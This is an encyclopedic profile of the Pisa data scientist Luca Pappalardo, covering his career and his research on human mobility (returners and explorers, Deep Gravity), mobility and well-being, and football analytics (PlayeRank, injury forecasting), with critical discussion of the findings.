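# Luca Pappalardo: career and research in data science and AI

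## Who is Luca Pappalardo, and what posts has he held?

Luca Pappalardo is an Italian computer scientist who studies human behaviour through digital traces such as phone records and car GPS tracks. He works in Pisa, where he is a senior researcher at ISTI-CNR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council, and a part-time associate professor at the Scuola Normale Superiore. Much of his work concerns human mobility, or how people move. He has also published on football data and, more recently, on how people and AI systems influence each other.

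Pappalardo's field is data mining, the use of algorithms to find patterns in large data sets. Researchers often look for these patterns in records kept for another purpose, such as the call logs a phone company uses for billing. The same approach can be applied to many subjects. The publication list in Pappalardo's *Curriculum Vitae et Studiorum* includes a paper with Riccardo Guidotti and others on predicting what shoppers will buy, and another with Vasiliki Voukelatou and others on estimating how peaceful a country is from world news coverage.

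### The institutions

The CNR (Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche) is Italy's national public research body, with institutes across the sciences. ISTI-CNR, the Institute of Information Science and Technologies, is one of its institutes in Pisa. Two older CNR institutes, CNUCE and IEI, merged to form it in 2002, according to the University of Pisa's profile of the computer scientist Domenico Laforenza.

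At ISTI-CNR, Pappalardo belongs to the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD-Lab), which the institute runs jointly with the University of Pisa's computer science department. The lab is older than the institute, and Fosca Giannotti has co-led it since 1996, according to the Scuola Normale Superiore's staff directory, *Faculty of sciences*, which also lists the Scuola Normale as a third partner.

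The Scuola Normale Superiore is separate from the neighbouring University of Pisa. Napoleon had it set up in October 1810, and it has a special status in Italian law as an autonomous university institute. Its *Action Plan 2024-2027* (2024) lists the school's subjects as the humanities, mathematics and the natural sciences.

### Salerno and the Pisa doctorate

Pappalardo was born in Salerno, in southern Italy, in 1984. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from the University of Salerno in 2007 and a master's degree there in 2010. He also earned a piano diploma from the city's conservatory in 2007. In 2011 he began a PhD at the University of Pisa and joined the KDD-Lab as a research associate. An old student page at the University of Pisa also lists him as an associate researcher at a second CNR laboratory, UILab.

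Pappalardo's thesis combined data mining with network science, the study of systems as sets of nodes and the links between them. His profile on the KDD-Lab site, *Pappalardo Luca*, lists the thesis title as "Human Mobility, Social Networks and Economic Development". In the part on mobility, he used phone and GPS data to sort people into "returners" and "explorers", a division he and his co-authors published in 2015.

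The thesis's chapters on social networks presented Tiles, an algorithm that follows the history of each community as new interactions stream in. A community is a group of people with many more links among themselves than to anyone outside, and these groups keep changing as people make and drop contacts. Giulio Rossetti, Pappalardo, Dino Pedreschi and Giannotti later published Tiles in the journal *Machine Learning*. Pappalardo also studied how musical tastes spread on a music site, and found that certain users acted as leaders whose choices spread through the network in three distinct patterns.

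In the economic part of the work, the diversity of people's movements correlated strongly with measures of well-being across municipalities and provinces. The correlation doesn't show whether prosperity makes people's movements more varied or the reverse. This matters less for the use he had in mind, because a statistical office that wants an early estimate of how an area is doing needs an indicator that tracks well-being, whatever the cause.

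The year of Pappalardo's doctorate differs between sources. It is 2014 in his KDD-Lab profile and in *Luca Pappalardo*, a biography from about 2020 on the Italian science site Science in the net, but 2015 in his CV. His thesis is dated 14 December 2014, so he probably finished it then and received the degree in 2015, though no source states this.

### Pedreschi and Giannotti

Pappalardo does not name his doctoral supervisors in his CV or his KDD-Lab profile. The catalogue entry for his thesis lists Pedreschi and Giannotti alongside him without giving their roles, though supervisor is by far the most likely role for both.

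Dino Pedreschi is a full professor of computer science at the University of Pisa. He works on data mining and responsible AI, including whether an algorithm treats people fairly and whether anyone can explain its decisions. He co-wrote the earliest paper in Pappalardo's CV, a 2012 study with Rossetti of how to tell strong friendships from weak ones when people are connected through several networks at once. By early 2014 Pedreschi and Pappalardo were supervising students together. One of them, Pierpaolo Paolini, used data from France for a master's thesis, *Social networks, human mobility and economic development* (2014). Its title is very close to that of Pappalardo's doctoral thesis.

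Giannotti studied computer science at Pisa and in 2007 became a director of research at ISTI-CNR, the institute Pappalardo later joined. She moved to a chair at the Scuola Normale in 2021, three years before he was appointed there.

Pedreschi co-authored 26 of the 70 entries on Pappalardo's publication list, which runs to 2023, and Giannotti co-authored 21, with a good deal of overlap. Much of the early work in particular was done by a group rather than by Pappalardo alone.

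### Boston, Rio and Budapest

As a doctoral student, Pappalardo spent two periods in the laboratory of Albert-László Barabási, a physicist at Northeastern University in Boston and one of the founders of modern network science. The first was from September to December 2012 and the second from April to July 2013. His CV lists several further visits to Northeastern up to 2017, without the name of the host group. Barabási co-wrote the 2015 paper on returners and explorers with Pappalardo, Filippo Simini, Salvatore Rinzivillo, Pedreschi and Giannotti.

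A decade later, Barabási co-wrote *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people and algorithms influence each other. It has 17 authors, including Giannotti.

Pappalardo also visited the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro in September 2013, and from January to August 2014 he was at the University of Technology and Economics and the Central European University, both in Budapest. Science in the net describes his job at the University of Technology as postdoctoral, but Pappalardo's own term, "researcher", fits better because the stay ended months before the date on his thesis. János Kertész of the Central European University also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

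### From postdoc to senior researcher

After his doctorate, Pappalardo stayed in Pisa. He was a postdoctoral researcher in the university's computer science department until 2017 and then moved to ISTI-CNR. His CV gives 2014 as the starting year of the postdoctoral post, while the biography by Science in the net gives 2015, the same one-year difference as for his doctorate.

Sources differ on Pappalardo's status in his first two years there. His CV lists a postdoctoral post from 2017 to 2019 and the senior researcher's post from 2019 onwards. DigiCosme's *2022 I Luca PAPPALARDO*, a page from a French computer science programme in the Saclay area near Paris, describes him as a full-time researcher at the institute since 2017. Both can be true, since a postdoc may well be full-time, and the CV is more detailed. By about 2020 he was a permanent member of staff and had co-founded PlayeRank, a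 football data company that the University of Pisa recognises as a spin-off.

Four visiting professorships followed in quick succession:

- Universidad del Desarrollo, Santiago de Chile, in April 2022
- INRIA Saclay, a centre of France's national institute for computer science, in May and June 2022
- CentraleSupélec, an engineering school in the same Paris-Saclay area, in May 2023
- Sciences Po, the social science university in Paris, from January to May 2024

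The visit to Sciences Po is unusual for a data miner, but it fits Pappalardo's turn towards the social effects of AI. Emanuele Ferragina, a co-author of the 2025 coevolution paper, works at Sciences Po.

### The Scuola Normale post

Pappalardo has taught at the Scuola Normale since 2024, but his rank there differs between sources. His CV lists him as a part-time associate professor. He is also listed as an associate professor in the Network Science Institute's announcement of a talk he gave in February 2025, *City-AI Coevolution* (2025), and on the web page of a PhD course on AI's effects that he and Pedreschi taught in 2026. Slides from April 2026 list him as an assistant professor.

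In Italy, an associate professor normally has a permanent chair, while an assistant professor usually has a fixed-term contract. Three of the four descriptions use "associate", so that title is probably correct, and the slides may contain a mistake. However, all four descriptions come from Pappalardo or from a host of one of his talks, and none from the school.

Holding two posts like this is not unusual in Pisa. Under a 2012 decree, permanent CNR staff may teach and do research at a university, and university professors may do research at the CNR. A framework agreement between the CNR and the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, another school in Pisa, refers to this decree. It is not clear whether Pappalardo's appointment relies on the same provision.

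### Teaching at the University of Pisa

He began teaching at the university in 2014, as an assistant on a course in social network analysis. In 2018 he became an external professor on the master's degree in Data Science and Business Informatics. He taught Big Data Analytics there until 2022 and has since taught Geospatial Analytics, which is much closer to his research. He also teaches on a separate postgraduate programme in big data, first as an assistant in mobility data analysis and since 2023 as professor of a course that also covers time series.

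Pappalardo teaches Geospatial Analytics at the University of Pisa with Mirco Nanni of ISTI-CNR and Giovanni Mauro of the Scuola Normale. The course is running now, with lectures twice a week, in person only, from 18 September to 18 December 2026 and an oral exam at the end (University of Pisa, *783AA Geospatial Analytics A.A. 2026/27*). Mauro was a teaching assistant on the course the year before (University of Pisa, *783AA Geospatial Analytics A.A. 2025/26*).

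The syllabus follows the order in which a researcher would handle such data. Students begin with coordinate systems and tessellations, which divide a map into cells so that movements between them can be counted. They then study the data sources (phone records, GPS traces and geotagged posts) and how to clean the data. A raw GPS trace is a series of positions and times, so an analyst has to work out where the person stopped and divide the rest into trips before the trace is of much use. Students next learn the statistical laws of individual and collective movement, and finally models that predict a person's next location or generate artificial trips. Pappalardo lectures on the fundamentals, the data sources and the laws of individual mobility. Nanni teaches most of the spatial statistics and cleaning, and Mauro teaches the practical sessions in Python.

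One of the set readings is a paper in which Pappalardo, Leo Ferres, Manuel Sacasa, Ciro Cattuto and Loreto Bravo test methods for estimating where phone users live by comparing the results with the true locations of known individuals.

In his CV, Pappalardo reports supervising three postdocs at ISTI-CNR, six PhD students at Pisa, the Sapienza University of Rome and the Free University of Bolzano, and more than 20 bachelor's and master's students. Since 2023 he has sat on the board of Italy's national PhD programme in AI for society.

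### Editing, conferences and awards

Pappalardo has been an academic editor of the journal *PLoS One* since 2018 and a section editor of a newer sister journal on complex systems since 2023. He was a programme chair of NetSci-X, a network science conference, in Buenos Aires in 2023. He was also general chair of the European Mobility Symposium in 2024 and programme chair of a conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence in 2025, both in Pisa. He has given a TEDx talk on AI in sport and health and appeared on *Superquark*, the main science programme of Italian state television.

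Most of his prizes are early-career awards. His institute, ISTI-CNR, gave him its Young Researcher Award six times between 2013 and 2020, according to his CV, though Science in the net lists only four, for 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2019. A 2013 mobility grant from the institute, which the biography lists separately, may explain part of the difference. He also won a 2014 grant from Google and ISTAT, Italy's statistics office, for producing official statistics from big data, and received an honourable mention in a national prize for young researchers in 2020. He was a runner-up in the CIKM AnalytiCup, a data competition, in 2017.

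According to his CV, Pappalardo had 3,873 citations on Google Scholar as of 14 December 2023 and an h-index of 31, meaning that 31 of his papers had at least 31 citations each. These figures are now almost three years old. Other parts of the CV run into 2025, so he has evidently updated his posts but not the citation figures.

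## What did he find out about how people travel?

Pappalardo's main result on how individuals move, from 2015, is that people divide into "returners" and "explorers". His main work on flows, the numbers of people who travel from one place to another, is Deep Gravity, a neural network from 2021 that estimates the flow between two places when there are no records of past trips between them.

### Returners and explorers

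By the early 2010s, researchers had established that people differ enormously in how far they travel, yet most are predictable because they keep to a routine. These two facts were hard to reconcile. In *Returners and explorers dichotomy in human mobility* (2015), Pappalardo, Simini and colleagues asked how much of a person's typical travel distance comes from that routine.

They used two data sets. The first was three months of call records from a European phone company, which show the tower that handled each call. From about 3 million customers they kept 67,000 who appeared in more than two places and made, on average, at least one call every two hours. The second was a month of GPS tracks from May 2011, for about 46,000 vehicles that passed through a 250 by 250 km square in central Italy. They matched each stop to a census cell to get a list of places for each vehicle, like the list of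 towers for each phone user.

To measure how widely someone ranges, they used the radius of gyration, a quantity borrowed from physics:

$$r_g = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in L} n_i\,|\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{cm}|^2}$$

Here *L* is the set of places the person visited, *nᵢ* is the number of visits to place *i* (or the time spent there), and *N* is the total over all places. The vector **r***ᵢ* is the position of place *i*, and **r***cm* is the person's centre of mass, the average of these positions weighted by visits. The radius is measured in kilometres and is small for someone who lives, works and shops in one neighbourhood.

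The authors then repeated the calculation using only the *k* places the person visits most:

$$r_g^{(k)} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i\,|\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{cm}^{(k)}|^2}$$

The total *N_k* and the centre of mass now come from those *k* places alone. A person is a *k*-returner if this restricted radius is more than half the full radius, and a *k*-explorer if it is less than half. The later study *Returners and explorers dichotomy in the face of natural hazards* applies the same rule to movement in disasters.

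To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose all of a woman's places lie along one straight road. Her home is at kilometre 0 (60 visits), her office at kilometre 10 (30 visits) and her parents' house at kilometre 100 (10 visits). Her centre of mass is at kilometre 13, so her full radius is √((60 × 13² + 30 × 3² + 10 × 87²) / 100), or about 29 km. Counting only her home and office, the radius is about 5 km, well under half the full radius, so she is a two-explorer.

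If her office were at kilometre 50 and everything else stayed the same, her full radius would rise only slightly, to about 34 km, but her two-place radius would jump to about 24 km, making her a two-returner. The word "explorer" is a little misleading, since in the first case she may well visit her parents on the same day every month. It means only that her most visited places don't account for her range.

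The authors found that few people fall near the dividing line, especially among those who travel far, which suggests that the two groups are not just a product of the rule. The distribution of the ratio of the restricted radius to the full one had one peak near 0 and another near 1. Two other ways of sorting people, a machine-learning classifier and a clustering algorithm, gave similar groups.

In the phone data, explorers outnumber returners when *k* is small, and the two groups are about equal at *k* = 4. In the car data, returners are always the majority. The authors think this is probably because car records leave out train and plane journeys, which are often long and rare. Without these journeys, a driver's full radius looks too small, so the driver looks more like a returner.

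The split also showed up in people's friendships. About 27% of two-returners had another two-returner as their most-called contact, against at most 21% in 100,000 random reassignments of these contacts. For two-explorers the figures were 81% and 78%. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and they don't show whether people pick friends who travel as they do or come to travel like their friends.

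The authors also studied how explorers affect the spread of epidemics. They built networks of car trips in Tuscany from random samples of 10,000 individuals, with different shares of explorers. For each network, they calculated a number that must be above 1 for an infection to spread across the whole network. This number rose with the share of explorers. They used a simplified model of infection and wrote that accurate estimates would need a more refined one.

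### Explaining the split

A good model of movement should produce both groups without having them built in. Pappalardo and his co-authors first tried the exploration and preferential return (EPR) model, which Chaoming Song, Barabási and others had published in 2010. At each move, a simulated traveller either tries a new place or returns to a known one. Travellers try new places less often as they get to know more places, and they are more likely to return to the places they have visited most.

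The EPR model failed this test badly. Among 67,000 simulated travellers, returners and explorers were equally common only at *k* ≈ 60, compared with *k* = 4 for real phone users. Pappalardo and his co-authors suspected that the model let people jump any distance, so a few huge trips inflated their radius. In their own version, d-EPR, travellers who explore tend to choose places that are nearby and popular, as measured by the total number of calls made there. This model also produces both groups, and they are equally common at *k* ≈ 9, still about twice the value for real people.

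A decade later Song helped find another fault in the original EPR model. In *Switching exploration modes in human mobility*, Zhong, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared the model with the tracks of about two million phone users in the United States. The places people actually visit form several separate clusters, but the model tends to produce a single cluster around the home. The researchers therefore let simulated travellers switch between moving within a cluster and moving to another, with different exploration habits for each. The revised model matched the real clusters closely and predicted long trips better.

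The 2015 paper's claim that being a returner or an explorer is a lasting trait is less certain. Armantalab, Hawkins and Kontar (2025), in *Mobility Behavior Evolution During Extended Emergencies*, applied the method to phone-location data from a dense urban area in Japan. The value of *k* at which the groups balance rose from 3 after one week of observation to 4 after two weeks and 6 after six to eight weeks, so a person's label depends partly on how long they are observed. During a 15-day emergency, 49% of explorers became returners and 36% of returners became explorers. Some of this switching may be noise, since two weeks is a short time to classify anyone.

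### Deep Gravity

Planners often need to know how many people travel between two places where nobody has counted them. The standard tool is the gravity model, which the linguist George Zipf proposed in 1946 by analogy with Newton's law: flows increase with population and fall with distance. Simini, Barlacchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Gravity model for mobility flows generation*, started from this version, in which the total number of trips leaving each place is already known:

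$$T_{ij} = O_i \times \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{ik}}, \qquad A_{ij} = m_j^{\alpha}\, g(d_{ij})$$

*Tᵢⱼ* is the expected flow from place *i* to place *j*, *Oᵢ* is the number of trips leaving *i*, and *Aᵢⱼ* is the appeal of *j* to someone in *i*. That appeal depends on *mⱼ*, the population of *j*, raised to a power *α* that researchers fit to real flows, and on *g*, a function that usually falls as the distance *dᵢⱼ* grows. The fraction is the share of trips from *i* that end in *j*. Its denominator is the total appeal of all possible destinations, so the shares sum to one.

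Simini, Gianni Barlacchi, Massimiliano Luca and Pappalardo noticed that this formula is a very simple neural network. If *g* is a power of distance, *d* to the power *γ*, the model in effect gives each destination a score, *α* ln *mⱼ* + *γ* ln *dᵢⱼ*, then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Neural networks that sort things into classes end with this step, called softmax. Here the classes are the possible destinations.

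The authors could therefore keep the last step and replace the simple score with a more flexible one. Deep Gravity calculates the score with 15 hidden layers, which can pick up relationships that a weighted sum would miss. It uses 39 inputs: the distance, the two populations, and 18 geographical features for each end of the trip. The geographical features come from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and include land use, the length of each type of road, and the numbers of stations, restaurants, clinics, schools and shops.

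The authors divided England, Italy and New York State into squares of 25 by 25 km. They trained the network on half the squares and tested it on the rest, counting only trips that began and ended in the same square. The English and Italian flows were commuting trips from the 2011 censuses, while those for New York came from mobile phones. The main score was the common part of commuters (CPC), which in this test is the share of trips that a model sends to the right destination. The authors also built two intermediate models, one with the extra layers but not the extra inputs, and one with the extra inputs but not the extra layers.

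| Model | Inputs | England | Italy | New York State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Population and distance | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Nonlinear Gravity (extra layers) | Population and distance | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Multi-Feature Gravity (single layer) | All 39 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Deep Gravity | All 39 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

Deep Gravity did best everywhere. The paper's headline gains over the gravity model were 66% in Italy, 246% in England and 1,076% in New York State. These figures are for the most populous tenth of the squares, where there are many plausible destinations, and they are large partly because the gravity model does so poorly there. In England's most populous squares, Deep Gravity still predicted the right destination for only 28% of trips, compared with 8% for the gravity model.

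In England, most of the improvement came from the geographical features. The map data help the network tell business districts from populous areas that are mainly housing, which few people commute to. In New York State, the extra features added almost nothing. The "population" of each area there was estimated by adding up the phone trips that left it, which may have made it an unusually good guide to where people go.

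Deep Gravity can also be used for cities it wasn't trained on. The authors trained it on eight of nine large English cities and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each city in turn. The scores stayed close to those in the main test, and for London they rose slightly. But the network still needs the total number of trips leaving each area, which a planner may not have.

The strongest challenge to Deep Gravity is that a short formula may do as well. In *Human mobility is well described by closed-form gravity-like models* (2023), Cabanas-Tirapu, Danús and colleagues used an algorithm to search for formulas that use only population and distance. They compared these with Deep Gravity and other models on flows between towns in six US states. Deep Gravity had the best CPC in one state but was never best on the three other measures of error. The new formulas also beat it on all four measures when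 they repeated the New York test with small squares.

These authors point out that CPC depends mostly on how well a model predicts large flows, and that Deep Gravity tends to underestimate small ones. One of their own formulas failed badly in California, where it overestimated a few very large flows so much that its CPC fell to almost zero. They did not repeat the English test, where the map data had helped most.

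### Movement and prosperity

Pappalardo's doctoral work had linked varied movement to local well-being, and a later paper, *An analytical framework to nowcast well-being using mobile phone data* (Pappalardo, Vanhoof and colleagues, 2016), gives the details for France. The researchers began with 45 days of call records from 20 million customers of the phone company Orange and kept about 6 million who called often enough. They assigned each user to a home area based on the tower that handled most of their night-time calls, then averaged the results for each of 5,100 municipalities. Their key measure was mobility diversity, which is high when someone makes many different trips about equally often and low when a few trips dominate. Municipalities with higher mobility diversity had higher incomes and less deprivation. Together with population density and three other phone measures, mobility diversity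 explained 25% of the variation in income between municipalities and 43% of the variation in deprivation, compared with 11% for density alone. It contributed more than any other measure, and far more than the diversity of people's phone contacts. This is useful because phone companies rarely release data on who calls whom.

Many of these methods are now available in scikit-mobility, a free Python library written by Pappalardo, Simini and colleagues. *Scikit-mobility* (2019) describes the library's tools for cleaning movement data, calculating measures such as the radius of gyration, simulating trips and estimating privacy risks.

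### Who is missing from the data

The people in phone companies' call records are not a fair sample of the population. Pappalardo, Manley and colleagues (2023), in *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science*, write that phone owners tend to be wealthier, younger and better educated than other people, and are more often men. This bias varies by country, with 122 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in rich countries in 2020 and 59 in poor ones. Poorer users who pay for each call make fewer calls, which leaves more gaps in the record of their movements. Location is less precise in the countryside, where one antenna may cover 100 square kilometres or more.

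Researchers narrow the sample further when they select users with enough data. The 67,000 people in the returners and explorers study were only about 2% of the customers in the original records, and they were unusually heavy phone users, averaging at least 12 calls a day. The French study required only one call every two days, but this still excluded about 14 million of its 20 million users. Car data instead leave out people who don't drive, and because a GPS device follows the vehicle, a couple who share a car look like one person.

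Pappalardo and his co-authors describe partial remedies, such as reweighting the sample or combining several sources, but no standard solution. The corrections are hard to check because researchers rarely have a complete record of real movements.

### Where the field stands

In the same 2023 paper, Pappalardo and colleagues argue that researchers have found many regularities in movement but don't fully understand why they arise. Simple models such as EPR are easy to interpret and work in many places, but they leave a lot out. Neural networks capture more, but it is hard to see how they reach their answers, and they may fail far from where they were trained. He and his colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and want more work on how people remember and picture space, since pedestrians and drivers often don't take the shortest route.

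Some newer models do combine them. *Transferable Human Mobility Network Reconstruction with neuroGravity* (2026) describes a system that starts from a gravity-style estimate and uses a neural network to set the parameters. Its designers tested it on six cities, including Boston, Bogotá and Riyadh, and also revised Deep Gravity to fix limitations in the original.

Deep Gravity is now mainly a baseline for newer models. In *GeoFlow* (2026), it is one of ten models that a new method outperforms overall. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) lists the best recent result as a CPC of about 0.59, from a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. The same paper lists a score of about 0.32 for the ordinary gravity model, which is what Deep Gravity scored in England, so scores from different data sets are little help in judging which model is better.

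*LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) surveys how large language models are used to plan itineraries, simulate and predict movement, and work out the purpose of trips.

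## What did he do with football data?

Pappalardo's main football project is PlayeRank, an algorithm from 2019 that rates players by what they do on the ball. He also helped publish a large open collection of match records and build a model that forecasts injuries from training data. Paolo Cintia, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, co-wrote most of this work.

### Match records

Wyscout, a company that sells data to football clubs and scouts, turns the video of a match into a list of events such as passes, shots, tackles and fouls. Each record gives the player, the type of action, the time in seconds since the half began, and the position on the pitch. The position is recorded as two percentages, which measure how close the event is to the opponents' goal and to the right-hand side. Tags add details, such as whether a pass was accurate.

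For example, when Lazio played Inter on 20 May 2018, Inter's Rafinha made an accurate pass 2.4 seconds after the start, from position (49, 50) to (38, 58). He was almost exactly in the middle of the pitch and played the ball back towards his own half, slightly to the right.

*A public data set of spatio-temporal match events in soccer competitions* (Pappalardo, Cintia and colleagues, *Scientific Data*, 2019) accompanied the open collection and describes how Wyscout tags matches. Three people tag each match, one for each team and a supervisor. Software then looks for missed events and impossible sequences, and staff recheck a sample of matches by hand.

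The collection has 3,251,294 events from 1,941 matches and covers 4,299 players. It includes the 2017/18 season of the top men's divisions in Spain, England, Italy, Germany and France, and the men's 2018 World Cup and 2016 European Championship. An average match has 1,682 events, about half of them passes and only 1.5% shots. Companies rarely release such data, and Pappalardo and his co-authors believed theirs was the largest open collection of its kind at the time.

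Other researchers have probably used the dataset since. *Passing path predicts shooting outcome in football* draws on Wyscout records of exactly 1,941 matches. Free data is also available from another company, StatsBomb. *When, where, and for whom do errors compound* uses 330 StatsBomb matches, with about 3,600 events per match, roughly twice as many as in the Wyscout records.

Event records leave out what players do away from the ball, such as making a run that draws a defender out of position. Researchers need the positions of all the players throughout the match to study this, and open position data are much scarcer than open event data. *An integrated dataset of spatiotemporal and event data in elite soccer* (Bassek, Rein and colleagues, 2025) provides them for just seven German matches.

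### How PlayeRank works

*PlayeRank* (2019) used a much larger private collection from Wyscout, with 31.5 million events from 19,619 matches in 18 competitions. Pappalardo wrote the paper with Cintia, Paolo Ferragina, Emanuele Massucco of Wyscout, Pedreschi and Giannotti.

The main difficulty in rating players was that nobody has an objective score for how well a player played, so an algorithm has nothing to learn from. Teams do have results, and Pappalardo and Cintia (2017) had already found, across more than 6,000 games in six European leagues, that a team's typical performance was significantly related to its final league position. PlayeRank therefore uses team results to work out the value of each action, then applies these values to individual players.

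They began by describing each player's performance in a match with 76 counts. Each count covers one kind of action and outcome, such as accurate crosses, lost aerial duels or yellow cards for protesting. They rescaled the counts to run from 0 to 1. They left out goals because the match result already reflects them.

Next, they added up the counts for each team and trained a linear classifier to tell wins from draws and defeats. The classifier multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a win if the total is high enough. Training finds the weights that best separate the two groups. On matches held back for testing, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for a rule that never predicts a win. Assists had the largest positive weights, followed by key passes and accurate shots. Red and yellow cards had strongly negative weights, especially cards for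 handball and violent fouls.

The same weights then give the rating of player *u* in match *m*:

$$r(u,m) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{76} w_i\,x_i$$

Here *xᵢ* is the player's count for action *i*, *wᵢ* is the weight of that action, and *R* is a constant that keeps the rating between 0 and 1. In a simplified example from the paper, a player makes 25 passes (weight 0.05), takes two shots (weight 0.5) and gets a yellow card (weight −0.2). The total is 1.25 + 1 − 0.2 = 2.05, which is then divided by *R*.

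One weakness of this approach is that it rewards whatever winning teams tend to do, even if it isn't what made them win. A team that is two goals up may play differently because it is ahead, and the weights can't separate that from the play that put it ahead.

To find the role of each player except goalkeepers, Pappalardo and his colleagues averaged the positions of all the player's events in a match and used a clustering algorithm to group these averages. Eight groups gave the clearest separation, and Wyscout's scouts named them: left, right and central forwards; left, right and central "fielders", who include midfielders, wingers and full-backs; and left and right central backs. A player appears in the ranking for a role if he played at least 40% of his matches in that role, so he can appear in at most two rankings.

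Separate rankings matter because ratings differ a lot between roles. Marcelo of Real Madrid was the top left fielder, but his rating was below the average for left or right forwards. Lionel Messi came first among the right forwards and Neymar among the left forwards. These rankings average each player's ratings over many matches, giving recent matches more weight.

Excellent performances were rare even for the best players. A performance counted as excellent if its rating was more than two standard deviations above the average. About 5% of performances were excellent, and only 11% of players ever had one. Neymar had one in 21% of his matches.

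In a preprint of the paper, Pappalardo, Massucco and colleagues (2018) also measured versatility, which is high when a player splits his matches evenly among many roles. On a scale from 0 to 1, Neymar scored 0.016, while Barcelona's Sergi Roberto, who played in all eight roles, scored 0.45.

### The problem with goals

Schmidt, Lillo and Bustos (2024), in *Revisiting PlayeRank*, found that the weights in the project's online code did include goals, which had the largest positive weight. Some other weights made little sense. Losing an aerial duel, for example, had a higher weight than winning one. When they retrained the classifier without goals, assists had the largest positive weights and red cards the most negative, as one would expect.

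The 2019 paper also describes assists as the most valuable actions, so its ratings may well exclude goals, as stated, and the mistake may affect only the online version. Even then, goals influence the ratings indirectly, because a pass normally counts as an assist only if the teammate scores.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested their corrected weights on a women's match in Chile in 2023, updating the ratings every five minutes. One defender's rating was already falling in the first half, and she was sent off in the second. Her manager said afterwards that he hadn't noticed the decline and would probably have substituted her if he had. This is a single match, but it suggests that managers could use the ratings to help decide substitutions, with only free software and someone to log the events.

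### Comparison with scouts

To test PlayeRank's rankings, Pappalardo and his colleagues asked three professional scouts to compare 211 pairs of players who had the same role. For each pair, each scout chose the better player or called the two equal. The researchers dropped the 8% of pairs without a majority view, then checked how often PlayeRank also ranked the scouts' preferred player higher. Random choice would match the scouts' preference 50% of the time.

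| Distance between the players in the ranking | Match with the majority of scouts | Match when all three scouts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 68% | 74% |
| Up to 10 places | 59% | 61% |
| More than 20 places | 86% | 91% |

PlayeRank is therefore a good guide to large differences between players but not much better than chance for small ones. The scouts also found close pairs difficult and were unanimous on only 58% of them. Two older measures, based on passes and shots alone, matched the majority in at most 76% and 68% of pairs.

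All three scouts worked for Wyscout, which had supplied the data and employed one of the authors, so a test with outside scouts would be more convincing. Matching scouts' opinions also doesn't show that PlayeRank can find good players scouts have overlooked, which is probably what a club would most want from it.

### Forecasting injuries

In *Effective injury forecasting in soccer with GPS training data and machine learning* (2018), Rossi, Pappalardo and colleagues followed 26 players at one professional club for 23 weeks, from January to May 2014. The players wore GPS devices that recorded 931 individual training sessions. The club's medical staff recorded 23 non-contact injuries in that time.

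For each session, the researchers calculated 55 numbers, including the distance run, the number of sharp accelerations, and the player's workload over the last six days compared with the last 27. They trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data, to predict whether the player would get injured in the next session or match. They wanted a model that coaches could read, which ruled out a deep neural network.

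They judged it mainly by recall, the share of injuries it predicts, and precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. Low precision would lead a coach to rest healthy players. The tree had a recall of 80% and a precision of 50%, averaged over 10,000 repetitions with different splits of the data. Two common methods based on training load had a precision of about 4%.

The 50% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the tree correctly classified as safe 87% of the sessions that no injury followed. Only about 24 in every 1,000 sessions came just before an injury, so at the reported rates the tree would give about 19 correct warnings and 127 false ones per 1,000 sessions, a precision of 13%.

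The researchers also simulated a club that starts with no data and retrains the model every week, which is closer to how a club would use it. From the sixth week on, the tree predicted 9 of 14 injuries and gave about seven false warnings, a precision of 56%. It missed many of the early injuries and became reliable only after about 14 weeks. By then it used just three of the 55 numbers: a measure of previous injuries (the most important), recent high-speed running, and how little the player's daily distance varied.

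The authors concluded that the club could have prevented those nine injuries by resting the players. But they didn't test this, and rest might only have delayed some of the injuries.

The sample was so small that the tree's true recall is very uncertain. Even if the 14 injuries were typical, 9 correct predictions would be compatible with a recall of anywhere from about 39% to 84%. Half of the players had no injuries during the study and one had four, so the tree may partly have learned which players were prone to injury. The study suggests that injury history and training data were useful for predicting injuries at this club. It can't show that the same rules would work at clubs with different players and training methods, which the authors named as a question for future work.

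Later studies support the recall more than the precision. In *Predicting noncontact injuries of professional football players using machine learning* (2025), Freitas, Mostafa and colleagues followed 34 players at a Portuguese first-division club for a season with 18 injuries. Their best model had a recall of 71% and correctly classified 74% of the cases without an injury. However, it made a prediction for every player every day, and injuries made up only 0.2% of the observations, so fewer than one warning in 100 would be right.

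A third study, listed in the review *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence*, covered 25 players at the Greek club Asteras Tripolis over four years. Its model identified 73% of the injuries and correctly classified 85% of the cases without an injury. Both later research teams built their own models, each from a single club's data, so neither result shows whether the 2018 decision tree works on new players.

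### Later football papers

In *Explaining the difference between men's and women's football* (2021), Pappalardo, Rossi and colleagues compared 64 matches from the men's 2018 World Cup with 44 from the women's 2019 World Cup. Men's and women's teams took about the same number of shots. Men completed 84% of their passes and women 76%, but women's teams committed fewer fouls and won the ball back sooner. The faster recovery could mean that women press better or that their opponents lose the ball more easily. A classifier using 19 such measures identified teams as male or female with 93% accuracy, and pass accuracy was the most useful measure.

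The men were mostly professionals, while several women's teams included players who were not professional or had only recently become so, so some of the gap may come from unequal training time.

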